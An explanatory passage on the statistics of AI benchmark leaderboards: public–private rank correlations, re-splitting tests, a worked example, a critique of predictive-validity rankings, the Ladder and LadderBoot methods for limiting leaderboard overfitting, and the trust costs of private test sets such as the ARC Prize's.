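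Changing the scoring method can change how reliable the rankings are, without any new questions. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) ranked models by raw accuracy and by an ability estimate from a statistical model of the questions. Over ten random splits, the ability rankings agreed better between halves than the accuracy rankings did on all five benchmarks.

### Re-splitting the pooled questions

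With results for every question, an analyst can also test how unusual the real split is by pooling the public and private questions, dividing them at random into two sets of the original sizes, and recalculating ρ and Δ. Repeating this about 1,000 times shows the range of values that chance would produce. The Kaggle null model does something similar for one submission at a time. This method scores all systems on the same split each time, so it accounts for the chance that one set gets harder questions, which lower every system's score.

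If the organisers split the questions at random, and nobody used public feedback or trained on the public questions, the real split is just one more random split. A ρ lower than in 99% of the re-splits would therefore be hard to attribute to chance. Tuning, selection bias or contamination could explain it, but the comparison cannot separate them. If the organisers did not split at random, distribution shift could also explain it.

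An ordinary result does not rule out tuning. With few questions, the re-splits vary so much that even a large effect may not stand out. The analyst should also compute Δ for each re-split, because a gain that all entrants share does not affect ρ. Every re-split uses the same systems, so the method does not show how other entrants would have fared.

### A worked example

Suppose a contest has 200 public and 200 private questions, split at random, and eight teams enter. The organisers decide in advance to compare each team's final submission. They also score four untuned systems, which score 3, 5, 3.5 and 4.5 points lower on the private set than on the public set, an average drop of 4 points.

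| Team | Public score | Private score | Change | Public rank | Private rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 74.0 | 64.0 | −10.0 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 72.5 | 66.5 | −6.0 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 71.0 | 59.5 | −11.5 | 3 | 5 |
| D | 70.0 | 63.0 | −7.0 | 4 | 3 |
| E | 68.5 | 53.5 | −15.0 | 5 | 8 |
| F | 66.0 | 60.5 | −5.5 | 6 | 4 |
| G | 64.5 | 56.0 | −8.5 | 7 | 7 |
| H | 61.5 | 57.0 | −4.5 | 8 | 6 |

The squared differences in rank add up to 24, so ρ = 1 − (6 × 24)/(8 × 63) ≈ 0.71, with a 95% interval of 0.02 to 0.94. The mean falls from 68.5 to 60.0, so Δ = −8.5.

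Team E stands out on a plot, but this is weak evidence against it. If two systems' results on a question have a correlation of 0.6, as in the earlier examples, at least one of eight teams would show a change this far from the average by chance in about one contest in six.

Suppose that random halves of the private set have an average correlation of 0.60. The reliability is then (2 × 0.60)/(1 + 0.60) = 0.75, and because the two sets are equally long, the highest expected ρ is also 0.75. Suppose too that 1,000 re-splits of the pooled questions give an average ρ of 0.74, and about 400 give 0.71 or below, so the observed order is about as stable as these questions allow.

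The fall in scores is harder to explain by chance. Subtracting the references' average change gives −8.5 − (−4) = −4.5 points. This corrected gap should have a standard deviation of about 1.9 points across re-splits, so only about 16 in 1,000 re-splits would produce a gap of 4.5 points or more in either direction. If each team had submitted the best of five similar attempts, selection bias would account for about 2.4 of the 4.5 points.

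Public scores ran about 4.5 points too high because of some mixture of tuning, selection and perhaps contamination. There is no sign that any of these changed the teams' ranking, but eight teams are too few to rule that out.

### Ranking agents by predictive validity

The ρ of 0.71 in this example is well below 0.85, the threshold in *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, even though luck is enough to explain it. That paper, by Dhaval Patel and a large group of colleagues, argues that leaderboards should rank agents by predictive validity instead of average score. It defines predictive validity as the correlation between agents' ranks on the original tasks and their ranks on new ones, and proposes three tests of it:

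- For held-out scenarios, researchers split an existing benchmark at random, keeping the same mix of task types in each part.
- For transfer between subsets, they rank agents on all but one type of equipment, test them on the remaining type, and repeat this for each type.
- For reworded questions, they change the phrasing, the names of machines or the way of giving dates, or add irrelevant details, so that the task itself stays the same.

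By the paper's criteria, its position would be well supported only if ρ is below 0.85 on at least two of the three tests and three other conditions hold. But low reliability alone can push ρ below 0.85. If both sets of tasks have a reliability of 0.7 and the agents' true ranks agree perfectly, the expected ρ is √(0.7 × 0.7) = 0.70. Even if the original tasks measured ability without error, the expected ρ would be only √0.7 ≈ 0.84. An expected ρ of 0.85 is possible only if both sets have a reliability of at least 0.85, or a higher reliability in one makes up for a lower one in the other.

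A larger study would not solve this. The paper calculates that 80 pairs of ranks are enough to tell a correlation of 0.85 from one of 0.95. With that many agents and an expected ρ of 0.70, the result would almost always be below 0.85, and the researchers would conclude that rankings do not transfer. Their planned pilot has the same weakness. They would take a ρ below 0.65 as such strong support for that conclusion that the main study could be smaller, but a benchmark with a reliability of 0.6 would be expected to produce a ρ that low even if rankings transferred perfectly.

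Researchers could use the ρ from the held-out test, adjusted for test length, as the expected maximum for the other two tests. A transfer correlation of 0.5 would be worrying if random splits gave 0.9, but unremarkable if they gave 0.55. The paper calls a pass on the held-out test uninformative and a failure damning, but a random split involves no real change in the tasks, so if nobody has tuned to one part, a low ρ mainly shows that the benchmark is too short or the agents too similar.

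There is also a difficulty with using predictive validity to rank agents. A correlation describes a whole group, so no single agent has one. The paper therefore proposes a separate score for each agent c:

PV(c) = α × (mean score) − β × (variation in rank across the three tests) − γ × (interquartile range of its scores on individual scenarios)

The interquartile range is the spread of the middle half of the scores. If scenarios are marked pass or fail, it is 1 for an agent that passes 60% of them and 0 for one that passes 20%, so the formula penalises the better agent. The rank term also rewards an agent that is consistently last. The paper leaves the form of the equation and the weights α, β and γ open, but proposes choosing the weights to match agents' ranks on the transfer and rewording tests. Checking whether the score predicts anything would then require new tasks.

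Another of its conditions is too easy to meet. The top ten by PV and the top ten by mean score must have a Jaccard overlap (shared members divided by distinct members across both lists) below 0.85. If the lists differ by only one agent, the overlap is 9/11 ≈ 0.82, which meets the condition.

The paper replies to three objections. The first is that average scores are good enough for comparing models. The paper replies that it makes a claim only about whether rankings transfer. The second is that predictive validity is itself a single number. The paper replies that researchers would report it for three tests, with intervals. That helps if the tests disagree, but low reliability would lower all three values. The third is that existing benchmark projects such as HELM already report many measures. The paper replies that these projects do not cover the steps an agent takes or how its parts work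 together.

It also acknowledges that nobody has run the full experiment, that all the evidence comes from industrial maintenance, and that no data connect the rankings to results in real use, such as how often operators override an agent. For now, the transfer correlations would be useful additions to a leaderboard if reported with their expected maximum, but the PV score is not ready to be the basis for the ranking.

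### More questions and less feedback

Adding tasks to a test slowly reduces both noise and the inflation of the best score. Xu and colleagues show that among closely matched systems this inflation shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of tasks. They estimate it at 0.9 points on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, so reducing it to 0.3 would take about 4,500 tasks. The top score on that benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points.

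Organisers can also release less information, by limiting submissions, rounding scores or answering only yes or no. The Ladder, Blum and Hardt's method, posts a new score only for a clear improvement. It works with losses, so lower is better. The organiser chooses a margin η, starts each entrant's posted loss at infinity, and does the following for every submission:

1. Calculate the submission's loss on the public items.
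2. If it is lower than the posted loss by more than η, round it to the nearest multiple of η and post it.
3. Otherwise, post the previous figure again.

An entrant who makes a small lucky change sees the posted figure stay the same, so they learn nothing they can build on. Since losses lie between 0 and 1, the posted figure can improve only about 1/η times. This limits how many different sequences of feedback an entrant can see, however many submissions they make.

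Blum and Hardt define the error as the largest difference, at any point in the contest, between the posted loss and the true loss of the entrant's best submission so far. With n public items, k submissions and a suitable η, this error is with high probability at most on the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), whatever strategy the entrant uses. They also prove that no method can guarantee an error smaller than the order of √(log(k)/n).

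The Ladder's guarantee is loose for contests of ordinary size. With 4,000 public items and 95% confidence, the full inequality bounds the error at about 20 points after 100 submissions and 24 after 10,000. On a leaderboard that posts every score, the score of the coin-toss entrant described earlier would be 3.6 points too high after 100 submissions and about 31 too high after 10,000. The Ladder's main advantage in theory is that its error hardly grows with the number of submissions. It did much better than its guarantee in Blum and Hardt's simulated attack, where its bias was no larger than the best of k random submissions would show by luck.

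Choosing η in advance is difficult, so they also give a version that computes the margin from the data. It compares the new submission item by item with the previous best and requires the improvement to exceed the standard error of the difference. This is roughly a one-sided significance test at the 0.15 level.

They re-ran this version on the 1,785 usable entries from the Kaggle photo-quality competition. Only the entries in 6th and 8th place swapped in the private top ten, and only those in 5th, 6th and 7th changed places in the public top ten. Most of the public top ten were too close to separate anyway, since only two of the other nine differed significantly from the first on the private data after a correction for multiple comparisons. The re-run suggests that the Ladder does little harm to an honest leaderboard, but it could not show much benefit because this competition had little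 overfitting to prevent.

The Ladder is weaker on small test sets. Chaibub Neto and colleagues simulated an attacker who builds a model one measurement at a time, using the last improvement on the leaderboard to choose each one. The simulation used 120 samples, about a third of them in the public set, and 1,000 measurements unrelated to the outcome. After ten rounds and nearly 10,000 submissions, the public error was about 0.4, while the expected error on new data was about 1.

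Chaibub Neto and colleagues' remedy, LadderBoot, adds noise by posting the average score over random resamples of the public items. Averaging 10 resamples hid the useful improvements, but averaging 100 or more left them visible. An attacker could still submit the same model many times and average the replies, so organisers would have to limit submissions or reject duplicates. The researchers suggest that a contest that now allows 3 submissions might safely allow 30 or 300 with these methods, but they have no proof of a safe number.

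### The costs of private sets

Scores give away information about a private test set even when its questions stay secret. By 2024, for example, the ARC Prize had reported roughly 10,000 scores on its 100 private tasks. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* argues that every score returned to a developer makes a private set a little less private, and recommends replacing the questions regularly.

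The ARC Prize's second benchmark uses separate tasks for interim and final scores. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes 120 semi-private tasks for scores during a competition and another 120 for the final result. Testing a commercial model exposes the semi-private tasks to the company that runs it. ARC Prize's testing policy forbids these companies to keep the data, and the organisers plan a new version of the benchmark about once a year.

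The organisers also watch the difference between public and semi-private scores. A narrowing gap can be a warning, because it may mean that the semi-private tasks have leaked too. The organisers accept a new score from an outside submission only if its public and semi-private scores are within 10 points of each other on the first benchmark, 3 on the second and 15 on the third. The limits vary because the relative difficulty of the two sets varies between benchmarks. On the third, the policy describes the public games as harder than the semi-private ones, although the designers intended the public games to be easier.

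The 3-point limit seems too strict. If a system solves half of 120 tasks, chance alone can give its score a standard deviation of up to 4.6 points, so the limit could exclude many honest submissions. Measuring the gap and its uncertainty on untuned systems would give a better limit.

Outsiders also have to trust whoever holds the questions. Truong and colleagues point out that a company running a private benchmark may also sell access or advice to the developers it ranks. They recommend keeping the questions secret but publishing the design, including what the test is meant to measure and the evidence that it does. They follow the example of the SAT, the American college admissions test, whose owner keeps the current questions confidential but publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict college grades.

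The ARC Prize accepts money from AI companies, but discloses its donors and gives them no access to the private tasks. An outside academic panel reviews its methods, though not each result. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* describes a sealed exam, an alternative that requires less trust. Developers submit finished systems, an independent party runs them all on unseen questions, and the organisers then publish the questions and the scoring code. Anyone can check the result, but the organisers have to write new questions for the next round.
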